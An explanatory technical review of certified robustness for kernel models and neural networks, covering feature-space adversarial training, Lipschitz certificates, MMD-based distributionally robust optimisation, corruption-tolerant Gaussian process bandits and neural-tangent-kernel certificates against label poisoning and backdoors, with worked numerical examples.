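Adversarial training fits a model to the worst perturbed version of each data point, so at every step it must find the worst perturbation for the current model. For a nonlinear model, this search can miss the worst case.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, remove the inner search by giving the adversary more power. Since f(x) = ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩, disturbing the input replaces one bump with another. Ribeiro and colleagues instead let the adversary add any function u with ‖u‖ ≤ δ to the bump. The prediction becomes f(x) + ⟨f, u⟩. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the added term lies between −δ‖f‖ and δ‖f‖, and choosing u proportional to f or −f reaches these limits. For a measurement y, the worst squared error is therefore exactly

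(|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

Every input x' within kernel distance δ of x corresponds to an allowed u, namely k(·, x') − k(·, x). The formula is therefore at least as large as the worst squared error over those inputs, so a model that makes it small also has a small squared error on all of them. The formula can be large even when the model's error on those inputs is small, because most choices of u don't correspond to any input.

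Averaging over the data and multiplying out the square gives

mean squared error + 2δ‖f‖ · (mean absolute error) + δ²‖f‖².

The outer terms form the kernel ridge regression objective with λ = δ². The middle term strengthens the penalty when the model fits the data badly, so noisier data automatically lead to more smoothing.

The objective is convex, and repeated kernel ridge regression minimises it. The algorithm uses the fact that, for positive a and b, (a + b)² is the smallest value of

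a²/η + b²/(1 − η)

over all η between 0 and 1, reached at η = a/(a + b). (Ribeiro and colleagues print the reciprocal of this η.) Take a = |yᵢ − f(xᵢ)| and b = δ‖f‖, with a separate ηᵢ for each data point. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the ηᵢ fixed and fit f by kernel ridge regression, with weight 1/ηᵢ on the squared error at point i and with λ equal to the average of δ²/(1 − ηᵢ).
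2. Hold f fixed and recompute each ηᵢ from the formula.

Adding a small constant prevents division by zero at points the model fits exactly. The procedure usually converges within a few rounds, each of which takes about as much computation as one ordinary kernel ridge regression.

### Which input disturbances δ covers

To choose δ, the user has to translate a disturbance of the input into a kernel distance. For the Gaussian kernel, setting 2 − 2exp(−r²/2ℓ²) equal to δ² gives

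r = ℓ√(2 ln(2/(2 − δ²))),

which is close to δℓ when δ is small. Ribeiro and colleagues print δ in place of δ² here, because their derivation leaves out the square in the definition of the kernel distance. For δ = 0.1, the correct radius is 0.10 length scales and the printed formula gives 0.32. For δ = 0.01, the printed radius is ten times too large. The error doesn't affect the training method, but anyone who reads a certificate from the printed formula will claim protection that the mathematics doesn't provide.

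The adversary's extra power also limits how much robustness the method can offer. Suppose k(x, x) = 1 and δ ≥ 1. By the value bound, |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖, so

|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖ ≥ |y| − |f(x)| + ‖f‖ ≥ |y|.

The zero function attains the lower limit |y| at every data point, so no model does better than predicting zero everywhere. For the Gaussian kernel, δ = 1 corresponds to an input radius of 1.18 length scales. An adversary who can only move inputs, by at most that distance, would not always make the data useless. If every measurement equals 1, a model that stays near 1 at and around the data points still has a small error under this attack.

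### Results on clean and attacked data

For prediction without an adversary, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a δ proportional to 1/√n. Up to constants, their bound on the average squared error at the data points is σR/√n, where σ is the noise size and R is the norm of the true function. Kernel ridge regression has the same rate if the user sets λ using the ratio σ/R. If the user doesn't know this ratio, the bound becomes (σ² + R²)/√n. For σ = 0.1 and R = 3, σR is 0.3 and σ² + R² is 9.01, about 30 times as large.

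In practice, users tune λ by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues call their default comparable to cross-validation, but the default's error often fell more slowly with more data. For a non-smooth target and the Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, their measured rates imply that ten times the data cuts the squared error by 57% with the default and 77% with cross-validation. For smooth targets, the two were close.

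They then attacked models trained on five public data sets. The table shows results for Abalone, where the task is to predict a shellfish's age from eight measurements. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model as accurate as always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one.

| Training method | No attack | Total disturbance up to 0.1 | Each input disturbed by up to 0.1 |
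|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, cross-validated | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature-space training, default δ | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature-space training, δ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input-space adversarial training | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |

The default δ made the model much more robust without lowering its score on clean data. Raising δ to 0.1 gave the best result under the strongest attack, but reduced the clean score by a third. On a crime data set with 127 inputs, the model with the default δ matched ridge regression's clean score of 0.65 and scored 0.44 under the strongest attack, compared with 0.21 for ridge regression. On wine ratings, the scores under that attack were 0.06 for the model and −0.17 for ridge regression.

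The comparison with input-space training is less convincing. That method trains directly against the kind of disturbance used in the test, yet it barely improved on ordinary ridge regression. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that feature-space training is easier to optimise. Their paper also gives two conflicting sizes for the disturbances in input-space training, 0.05 in the text and 0.1 in the table. Better-tuned input-space training might close much of the gap.

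A stronger attack could lower the attacked scores further, so they are not certificates either. The certificate for each of these models is the bound ‖f‖ · d(x, x') on how much a prediction can change when the input changes from x to x'. Anyone with the fitted coefficients can compute this bound, but the published scores don't include it.

### Why deep networks are harder to certify

The certificate from the local slope also works for a neural network, given a valid upper bound on the network's slope. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and each piece corresponds to a different set of active units. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and any of them may be the steepest. Cranko and colleagues cite a proof by Scaman and Virmaux that computing the exact maximum slope is NP-hard, so no known method computes it quickly for every network.

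The standard shortcut for bounding a network's maximum slope is to multiply the maximum slopes of its layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that this product is always an upper bound. It is often far too large, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave both inputs unchanged, so the true slope is 1, but the product is 100. With five such pairs in a row, the true slope is still 1, but the product is 10¹⁰.

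Luo and colleagues point out that earlier work gave the maximum slope of the sigmoid activation as 1 instead of 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that mistake alone makes the limit about a million times too large.

Local slopes help here too. Hein and Andriushchenko compared local and global slope limits on networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units. Certificates from the global limit averaged 21% to 69% of the size of the local ones on MNIST, depending on the training method, and 13% to 24% on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. But the local method has to follow almost every path through the network, so the computation it needs grows rapidly with depth, and they left tight certificates for deep networks as an open problem.

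Another approach is to design the network so that the product can't grow. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing any distance, so its slope is exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep weight matrices orthogonal during training. One, the Cayley transform, turns any matrix B whose transpose is −B into the orthogonal matrix (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. If every layer is orthogonal and every activation has a slope of at most 1, the whole network also has a slope of at most 1. The difference between two class scores then has a slope of at most √2, so a gap of 0.7 between the top two scores certifies a radius of 0.49. This certificate is as quick to compute as a kernel certificate, but the network can't fit data that require a steeper slope.

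### Borrowing an RKHS norm for a network

Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, apply the difference bound to convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. They use a kernel built in layers whose RKHS contains such networks, provided that a smooth approximation replaces each ReLU. In this space, the kernel distance between two inputs is at most their ordinary distance, so

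|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ ‖f‖ · |x − x'|.

Nobody can compute this norm exactly for a trained network, but it has computable upper and lower bounds. The change in output that an attack produces, divided by the length of the perturbation, is a lower bound, and so is the length of the network's gradient at any input. The upper bound comes from the maximum slopes of the layers. Bietti and colleagues used each bound as a training penalty or constraint, and also combined them.

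The penalties helped when data were scarce. With 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and an 11-layer network, accuracy rose from 51.3% with ordinary weight decay to 54.8% with a gradient penalty. Adding a constraint on the layers' slopes raised it to 55.2%. On a protein classification task, combining a penalty with a constraint raised the average score from 0.43 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The image results are probably better than someone with only 1,000 labelled images would get, because the researchers used another 10,000 to choose the settings.

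Standard adversarial training reduced the lower limit, which is the largest change in output that an attack could find, but raised the upper limit, which is the product of the layers' slopes. Bietti and colleagues infer that such networks may be stable only near the training data. That was enough to resist attacks on many test images, but it leaves a wide gap between the changes that attacks can find and the limits that anyone can prove. Penalising the lower limits kept the two closer together. Constraining only the layers' slopes did not produce robust networks.

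They also prove a result that covers stability and correctness together. Give each training image a margin, which is the model's score when its prediction is right and minus the size of the score when it is wrong. For an adversary who can disturb inputs by up to ε, the expected error rate on new data is, with high probability, at most

(share of training images with margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖) + (a term of order ‖f‖/(γ√n)),

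for any γ > 0. The bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, and it limits the average error, not the error on a particular image. It also needs ‖f‖. For their networks, Bietti and colleagues substituted the lower limit that attacks provide, which can make the error bound too small to be valid. With an ordinary kernel model, the user can insert the exact norm.

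## Protecting against shifted distributions and corrupted data

A certificate limits how much a prediction changes when its input changes. The average error over many predictions also depends on which inputs occur. A controller tuned on summer readings may have to work in winter, and some of those readings may be false.

### Distributions as points in the space

The kernel mean embedding of a distribution P over inputs is the function μ(P) in the RKHS obtained by averaging k(·, x) over inputs x drawn from P. By the reproducing property, the average under P of any function f in the space is ⟨f, μ(P)⟩. For a data set, the embedding is the average of k(·, x) over the n data points.

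The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions P and Q is the distance ‖μ(P) − μ(Q)‖. Its square is

(average of k(x, x')) + (average of k(y, y')) − 2 · (average of k(x, y)),

where x and x' are independent draws from P, and y and y' are independent draws from Q. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the largest difference between the two averages of any function with norm at most one. If each distribution is concentrated on a single input, the MMD is the kernel distance between the two inputs.

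With a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, the MMD between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 reaches 0.1 when their means are 0.23 apart. The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that the linear kernel compares only means, so the MMD between any two normal distributions with mean zero is zero, whatever their variances. Gaussian and Matérn kernels give different distributions different embeddings.

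Now let ℒ be a loss function in the RKHS, and suppose that the deployment distribution Q is within MMD distance ε of the data distribution P. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

average loss under Q − average loss under P = ⟨ℒ, μ(Q) − μ(P)⟩ ≤ ε‖ℒ‖.

With ε = 0.1 and ‖ℒ‖ = 2, the average loss rises by at most 0.2. Schön and colleagues used the same inequality in their barrier method to allow for errors in the estimated dynamics.

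Distributionally robust learning looks for the model with the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set. Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, take all distributions within ε of the data and minimise an upper bound on the worst-case average loss. This bound is the average loss on the data plus ε‖ℒ‖, where ‖ℒ‖ is the RKHS norm of the loss. The true worst case can be lower, because the RKHS function that attains the bound may not be the embedding of any distribution.

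For the Gaussian kernel, ε = 0.1 covers shifting every input by up to 0.1 length scales. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing a share p of a distribution moves it by at most 2p when k(x, x) = 1, so ε = 0.1 also covers replacing up to 5% of the inputs with arbitrary ones. By contrast, the transport distance that Cranko and colleagues used measures how far the inputs move on average, so moving even a few inputs far enough exceeds any limit.

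### Losses outside the space

The bound requires the loss to have a finite RKHS norm, and even squared error can fail to have one. For example, squaring the Gaussian bump exp(−x²/(2ℓ²)) gives exp(−x²/ℓ²), which is just too narrow to belong to the RKHS of the Gaussian kernel with length scale ℓ. Staib and Jegelka prove that the product of two functions in this RKHS belongs to the Gaussian RKHS with length scale ℓ/√2, and that its norm there is at most the product of the two original norms.

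In the earlier two-point example, the interpolant f₀ fits both readings exactly. If the true function f has a norm of at most 2, then ‖f − f₀‖² ≤ 4 − 1.018 = 2.98. The squared error (f − f₀)² therefore has a norm of at most 2.98 in the narrower kernel's space. Under any distribution within 0.1 of the two data points, as measured with the narrower kernel, the average squared error is at most 0.30. This calculation again requires the norm bound B, because the loss depends on the unknown function. It also assumes that this function stays the same when the inputs shift.

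Other losses jump. Suppose a controller fails whenever a disturbance x has size 2 or more, and let the loss be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. No Gaussian or Matérn RKHS contains this function. Zhu and colleagues handle such cases by finding a constant c and an RKHS function g with c + g(x) ≥ ℒ(x) at every possible input. The average loss under Q is then at most

c + (average of g over the data) + ε‖g‖.

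The best choice of c and g provably gives the exact worst-case average loss if the possible inputs form a closed and bounded set. The loss need not be continuous, but it must take the higher value at any jump.

Suppose, for example, that all recorded disturbances were 0 and the kernel is Gaussian with ℓ = 1. Then c = 1.157 and g(x) = −1.157 exp(−x²/2) satisfy the condition. Since c + g is zero at x = 0, the failure probability is at most 1.157ε, or 11.6% for ε = 0.1. Moving 9.0% of the probability equally to 2 and −2 is a shift of size 0.1, so no method could guarantee a failure probability below 9.0%.

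The condition must hold at every possible input, not only at the recorded ones. If we checked it only at x = 0, then c = 0 and g = 0 would pass, and we would wrongly conclude that the controller can't fail. Zhu and colleagues warn about this with a similar example. Their solver checks a finite sample of inputs, so its result holds only for distributions on those inputs.

In one test, they fitted a least-squares problem to ten values of an uncertain quantity between −0.5 and 0.5, then widened the test range to as much as five times the original. The kernel method lost less accuracy than ordinary least squares and was less cautious than a method that prepares for the worst single value. The widest test ranges went beyond the interval from −1 to 1 on which they had defined the problem, so the theory does not cover those results.

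A loss with no upper limit has no finite norm in the RKHS of a bounded kernel, because every function in that space is bounded. The worst-case average loss is also infinite, because an adversary can move a small share of the probability to inputs with ever larger losses while staying within ε.

Chen, Berrett and colleagues therefore first use data to find a bounded region that contains, say, 95% of the probability. If a share p of the distribution within that region may change arbitrarily, the worst average there is

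(1 − p) · (average loss) + p · (largest loss in the region).

With p = 0.05, an average loss of 0.5 and a largest loss of 10, this is 0.975. Limiting the contribution from outside the region is a separate step that requires an assumption about how heavy the tails are.

### How large ε should be

Finite data already make some distance necessary. If k(x, x) ≤ 1, Staib and Jegelka's result says that n independent samples are, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

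(2 + √(2 ln(1/δ)))/√n

of the distribution that produced them. For δ = 0.05, this is 0.44 with 100 samples and 0.1 with about 2,000. The number of inputs doesn't matter. For transport distance, the corresponding error shrinks like n^(−1/d), so with ten inputs, halving it takes 1,024 times the data instead of four times.

This ε covers sampling error only. By the triangle inequality, the distance from the data to the deployment distribution is at most the sampling error plus the distance between the training and deployment distributions. A million samples reduce the sampling error to 0.004 but don't change the distance between the distributions. In the example of the normal distributions, a shift of 0.23 in the mean requires adding 0.1 to ε, however much old data the engineer has. Zhu and colleagues note that the existing sample-based guarantees do not directly apply to shifted test data.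 Chen, Berrett and colleagues note that training data alone can't reveal how contaminated the deployment data will be without strong extra assumptions, which is much the same problem the engineer has with B.

An engineer can bound the size of the shift using a batch of inputs from the new conditions, even without measuring performance there. The engineer computes the MMD between this batch and one from the original conditions, then adds a sampling error for each batch. With 2,000 inputs per batch and a total probability of 5% that the bound fails, the two sampling errors add 0.21 to the measured distance.

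Sometimes the engineer has no data from the new conditions but has data from several related sources, such as other machines of the same type. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) embeds each source distribution as a point and fits a small ball around the points, leaving out at most a chosen share ν of them so that one unusual source doesn't inflate the ball. The set of distributions to prepare for takes its centre and radius from this ball.

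They assume that the new distribution comes from the same population as the M known ones. For exactly known sources, they prove that the probability of the new one falling outside a slightly enlarged ball is at most

ν + (a term of order 1/√M) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2M)).

With δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 0.39 for ten sources, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 600. Li and colleagues report good results on stock-ordering and investment problems with a small or moderate number of sources, which supports the method in practice. However, the theorem gives little assurance with so few sources.

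### False readings in the training data

So far, the inputs have shifted but the readings have been honest. Now suppose that a faulty sensor or an adversary replaces one reading with a false value. In kernel ridge regression, the coefficient of the bump at xᵢ is

αᵢ = rᵢ/(nλ),

where rᵢ = yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ) is the residual. A large enough false reading therefore moves the fit as far as an adversary likes. The Huber loss prevents this. It equals r² for residuals up to a chosen size c and continues as a straight line, 2c|r| − c², beyond it. The formula for αᵢ then contains the residual cut off at ±c, so no coefficient can exceed c/(nλ) in size.

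This example uses readings at x = 0, 1 and 2, a Gaussian kernel with ℓ = 1, nλ = 0.1 and c = 0.1. The correct readings are all 1, and an adversary changes the middle one.

| Middle reading | Squared loss, fit at x = 1 | Squared loss, fit at x = 0 | Huber loss, fit at x = 1 | Huber loss, fit at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 8.21 | 1.80 | 1.39 | 0.97 |
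| 100 | 80.4 | 10.6 | 1.39 | 0.97 |

If the safety threshold is 1.5, all three settings are unsafe. The false reading of 10 makes all of them look safe with squared loss, but none look safe with the Huber loss. The Gaussian process standard deviation doesn't help detect the error, because it doesn't depend on the readings.

Statisticians describe this sensitivity with the influence function, the rate at which the fit changes as a tiny share of the data distribution moves to one chosen input and reading. For squared loss, the influence function grows without limit as the reading grows. Christmann and Steinwart showed in 2007 that it stays bounded for a bounded kernel and a smooth convex loss with bounded slope. For finite data, if k(x, x) ≤ 1 and the loss is convex with slope at most L, replacing one reading with any value changes the fit at every input by at most L/(nλ). In the example, L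 = 0.2, so the bound is 2, and the actual change at x = 1 was 0.39.

The protection weakens as the number of false readings grows, because each one can add its own change. The scaling factors β derived earlier also don't apply here, because their proofs require the ridge regression prediction to be a fixed weighted sum of the readings. To keep those error bounds, an engineer has to assume a limit on the corruption instead.

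### An adversary during optimisation

*Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett, 2020) assumes such a limit for a learner who chooses settings one at a time. An adversary who knows the true function adds an amount cₜ to each reading, and the sizes of these amounts sum to at most C over the experiment.

An adversary with a small corruption budget can do lasting damage to the performance of GP-UCB, which always tries the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. In one example, the adversary lowers readings near the best setting by a third of its true value until it has used a total budget of 3.5. By then GP-UCB has ruled out that region, and it keeps sampling around a worse peak, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of trials.

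The learner can correct for the corruption by widening the error bound. The Cauchy–Schwarz step that handled noise also shows that the corruption shifts the prediction at x by at most (C/σ) · s(x), so the learner replaces β with β + C/σ. The wider bound holds at every input and after every trial, so an engineer can also use it for safety decisions. In the earlier example of ten trials at one setting, with an average of 2, B = 3 and σ = 0.1, the guaranteed performance was 1.78. It falls to 1.62 for C = 0.5 and to 1.46 for C = 1, which is below the threshold of 1.5.

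The wider bound is pessimistic here. A total corruption of 1 spread over ten readings at one setting moves their average by only 0.1, so the performance is still at least 1.67. Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, build an algorithm on this effect. It works in rounds of growing length:

1. Pick the settings with the largest posterior standard deviation, recomputing it only when the information gain has risen by a fixed amount, so that the same settings come up repeatedly.
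2. Try each chosen setting at least a minimum number of times and average its readings.
3. Discard every setting whose upper limit, widened for corruption, is below the best lower limit.

The averaging gives the same prediction as ridge regression, which already weights repeated inputs equally. Although it is presented as a new estimator, the protection comes from the repeated trials.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, corruption adds C√(γT) to the regret bound over T trials for the 2020 algorithm and Cγ^(3/2) for the 2022 one, where γ is the maximum information gain. The 2022 bound is lower only when γ is below √T. For the Gaussian kernel with d inputs, γ grows roughly like (ln T)^(d+1). If we treat that formula as exact, then over a million trials with one input, the added regret is about 13,800C under the 2020 bound and 2,600C under the 2022 bound. With two inputs, it is about 51,000C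 under the 2020 bound and 135,000C under the 2022 bound, which becomes the lower of the two only in much longer experiments.

No algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to C. Suppose the function has a single peak of height 1, either at A or at B, and the adversary hides it by reporting zero there. The learner can't find the peak until it has tried the right place about C times. If it first tries the wrong place that many times, it loses about C in performance.

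On a simulated robot pushing task, GP-UCB got much worse under the two most effective attacks, while the 2022 algorithm kept its performance. That algorithm requires a known value of C. The 2020 paper also covers two other cases, one where C is unknown and one where C is known but the adversary may do nothing. In the second, a fast learner handles most trials, and each trial goes to a slower, more robust learner with probability 1/C. This is meant to perform about as well as GP-UCB if nobody corrupts the readings.

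The adversary's knowledge matters as much as its budget. In the 2022 problem, the adversary sees the chosen setting before corrupting the reading. Bogunovic and colleagues cite a result by Kirschner and Krause showing that if the corruption can't depend on the chosen setting, the learner can keep its regret growing more slowly than T, even if the adversary corrupts every reading by up to a constant amount.

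## Carrying kernel analysis over to wide neural networks

The protections against false readings described so far apply to kernel models. Under certain conditions, a very wide neural network learns almost the same function as a kernel model, so a proof about the kernel model also applies to the network.

### From a network to a kernel

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with parameters w, and ∇f(x; w) for its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. Near the initial parameters w₀,

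f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

The right-hand side is linear in w, so it is a linear model whose features are the initial gradients. Its kernel is

Θ(x, x') = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x'; w₀),

the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Two inputs count as similar if the same parameter changes move the output at both.

This approximation is useful only if the gradients barely change during training. A small network with m hidden units, no activation function and a single number x as input shows when that happens:

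f(x) = (1/√m) Σ uⱼvⱼx.

Every weight starts at 1 or −1, and half of the products uⱼvⱼ are 1 and half are −1, so the initial output is zero. The kernel is (1/m) Σ (uⱼ² + vⱼ²) · xx', which starts at 2xx'. If gradient descent with tiny steps fits the single reading f(1) = y, the kernel after training is exactly

2√(1 + y²/m) · xx'.

For y = 4, the coefficient of xx' after training is 4.47 with 4 units, 2.15 with 100 and 2.002 with 10,000. In a wide network, many tiny weight changes add up to the required output, so the gradients hardly change. This also depends on dividing the output by √m. If we divide by m instead, training multiplies the kernel by √(1 + y²) however many units there are.

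Once the kernel is fixed, there is a formula for the whole training run. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, give it for squared error. If the initial output is zero, the output after training time t is

kₙ(x)ᵀK⁻¹(I − exp(−ηKt))y,

where η is the learning rate and the NTK supplies K and kₙ(x). Training fits a share 1 − exp(−ημt) of the component of the data along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ, so it learns components with large eigenvalues first. As t grows, the output approaches the smallest-norm interpolant.

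The equivalence requires that:

- the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity;
- the initial weights are independent normal draws, scaled to the width as above;
- the output layer is linear;
- the learning rate is very small.

The loss determines which kernel method the network matches. Squared error gives kernel regression. The hinge loss, which penalises only points on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it, gives a support vector machine (SVM) if there is also a penalty on the output weights.

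### Certificates against flipped labels

An SVM for two classes, labelled 1 and −1, predicts the sign of the score

Σ yᵢαᵢΘ(x, xᵢ),

where training chooses each αᵢ between 0 and a constant C. A smaller C means stronger regularisation.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, consider an adversary who flips some of the training labels before training. Each choice of flips produces a different trained model, and there are 3.7 billion ways to choose 6 labels out of 120. Their method avoids trying them all:

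1. Replace the network with an SVM that uses its NTK. The labels don't enter the kernel, so it stays the same whichever labels the adversary flips.
2. Replace training with its optimality conditions. The SVM's training problem is convex, so these conditions pick out exactly its solutions.
3. Represent each label by a binary variable. Linear inequalities can then express every product in the problem exactly, which leaves an integer program.
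4. Find the lowest score, in the direction of the original prediction, that the permitted flips can produce. If it is positive, no permitted attack changes the prediction. Otherwise, at least one attack does (a score of exactly zero counts as a change).

The tested networks classify the nodes of a graph. One data set, drawn from the citation network Cora-ML, has 1,245 scientific papers as nodes, split into two classes, and only 20 of them have labels. The table shows the share of 50 test predictions that stay the same under the worst choice of flips.

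| Flipped labels, out of 20 | Graph convolutional network | Same network without an activation function | Network that ignores citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.4% | 88.8% | 66.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 63.2% | 44.0% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 49.6% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 43.6% | 45.2% | 37.6% |
| 10 | 8.4% | 8.4% | 17.2% |

The shares barely fall between three and five flips, and Sabanayagam and colleagues have no explanation for this plateau.

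These figures assume that the adversary chooses one set of flips to damage as many of the 50 predictions as possible. Someone who depends on a single prediction has to assume that the adversary targets it. Under that stricter test, 79.1% of the best network's predictions were correct and certified against one flip, and no network had any prediction that could be certified against four.

The certificates get weaker with more classes. On Citeseer, a network of 2,110 papers in six classes with 120 labels, the graph convolutional network was 66% accurate. Its certified accuracy was 10.7% against one flipped label and zero against two.

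The integer program has three binary variables per label, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables. With only 20 labels, certifying 50 predictions together took 4.2 hours on average and up to three days.

### Poisoned inputs and larger data sets

An adversary who alters the training inputs also changes the kernel entries computed from them. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) computes upper and lower bounds on each entry, assuming each altered input moves by at most δ. Its integer program can then choose any combination of values within these bounds. This covers every allowed attack, but it also includes combinations that no attack could produce, because moving one input changes many entries together. A positive minimum therefore proves that the prediction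 is stable, but a negative minimum leaves open whether a real attack could change it.

The method also covers backdoor attacks, in which the adversary alters the test input as well. On graphs from Cora-ML and Wikipedia, Gosch and colleagues certified some predictions even when the adversary could slightly alter every labelled node. When tested against actual attacks, the certificates were nearly exact for small δ and too conservative for larger δ.

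Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, return to flipped labels and make the calculation fast enough for tens of thousands of images. They choose C so small that

C · Σⱼ |Θ(xᵢ, xⱼ)| ≤ 1 for every training point xᵢ.

Every αᵢ then equals C, whatever the labels are, so the score is proportional to Σ yᵢΘ(x, xᵢ). Flipping a label only reverses the sign of its contribution. If the contributions are 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the total is 9. Flipping the label with the largest contribution lowers the total to 1, and also flipping the next largest lowers it to −5. No single flip therefore changes the prediction, but some pairs of flips do. For several classes, a similar greedy count gives the exact answer for a single model.

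This requires very strong regularisation. With 50,000 training images and kernel values that average 0.5 in size, C can be at most 0.00004. The model then just adds up the labels, weighted by similarity. Kernel regression doesn't need this restriction, because its prediction is a fixed weighted sum of the labels for any λ.

On CIFAR-10, a single model of this kind still had some certified accuracy after 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also certified ensembles, which split the training data into parts, train one model on each and take a majority vote. Suppose 99 models vote 60 to 39. Earlier certificates were based on the assumption that one flip could change any model's vote, so 11 flips would reverse the result. If the NTK calculation shows that changing each model's vote takes at least five flips, reversing the result takes at least 55.

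With strong regularisation, half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images withstood 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the number fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. With weak regularisation, more parts helped, because a few flips could change a model's prediction even when the model had plenty of data.

The CIFAR-10 result provides little evidence about deep networks. The certified network has one hidden layer and no activation function, so its NTK is the ordinary inner product of its inputs, up to constants. Those inputs are features from another network that was trained without labels. The certificate therefore covers a linear classifier on features that the adversary can't alter.

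### Is a real network wide enough?

The certified shares from the integer programs all apply to infinitely wide networks. For a finite network whose narrowest layer has w units, Sabanayagam and colleagues cite a bound of order (ln w)/√w on the difference between the network's output and the SVM's score. The bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows.

A certificate carries over if this difference is smaller than the lowest score in the integer program. If that score is 0.05, the network must stay within 0.05 of the SVM on every training set the adversary could produce, not only on the clean one.

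The quantity (ln w)/√w is 0.22 for 1,000 units and 0.014 for a million, but these values omit a constant factor, so they cannot be compared with 0.05. Sabanayagam and colleagues acknowledge that NTK researchers have not worked out the constants. Their own version of the limit also contains the factor R^(3L+1), where R is the distance the weights may move and L is the number of layers, so doubling R in a four-layer network multiplies the limit by 8,192.

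We can calculate one part of the gap exactly. Take a layer of m ReLU units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aⱼ max(0, vⱼ·x),

where each aⱼ is 1 or −1 and the entries of vⱼ are standard normal. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle of θ radians, the NTK of the infinitely wide network is

(sin θ + 2(π − θ) cos θ)/(2π).

This kernel equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and 0.16 when they are at right angles. In a finite network with m units, the kernel value of an input with itself varies around 1 with a standard deviation of √(2/m), which is 4.5% for 1,000 units and 1% for 20,000. Training changes the kernel further.

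The certification papers do not measure how much finite networks trained on poisoned labels differ from the SVM. An engineer could measure this by training a network and the SVM on the clean data and on several poisoned versions. A difference well below the lowest score would be encouraging, but it would not prove anything about poisoned versions that were not tested.

Sosnin and colleagues' method works at finite width without the NTK. It bounds how far poisoned data could move each parameter during training, but the bounds widen at every step, so it certifies much less. When Mohgaonkar and colleagues compared the two methods on the same CIFAR-10 features, the NTK method certified more predictions throughout, although the certified models differed slightly.

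### What the kernel explains about adversarial examples

Tsilivis and Kempe tested whether the NTK predicts where a network is vulnerable. They computed small changes to images from the kernel and the training data, without using the trained network's weights. These changes reduced the corresponding networks' accuracy about as much as changes computed from the networks themselves. The networks were wide, had two layers and were trained with small learning rates, so they were close to the regime in which the theory applies. In that regime, the architecture and the data are enough to explain the vulnerability.

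The eigenvectors of the kernel matrix suggest how vulnerability to small disturbances arises. Tsilivis and Kempe split a trained kernel model into one component per eigenvector and treated each as a classifier. Components with large eigenvalues tended to be robust to small disturbances. Many with smaller eigenvalues still predicted the class on clean images but failed on disturbed ones. Since training fits the components with large eigenvalues first, a network learns the fragile ones later, while its accuracy on clean images is still rising. Removing the fragile components did not produce a model that was both accurate and robust.

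The shape of the ReLU kernel also makes certificates small. For a small angle θ between two inputs, the kernel distance is about √(θ/π), the same square-root behaviour that makes certificates small for the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2. If a model's score is a tenth of its norm, the difference bound certifies disturbances of only about 0.03 radians.

### The law of robustness

A model that fits noisy labels exactly needs many parameters to do so smoothly. Bubeck and Sellke quantified this in their law of robustness. For n training points with d inputs each, fitting the labels takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. Ignoring constants, that is about 47 million parameters for MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each.

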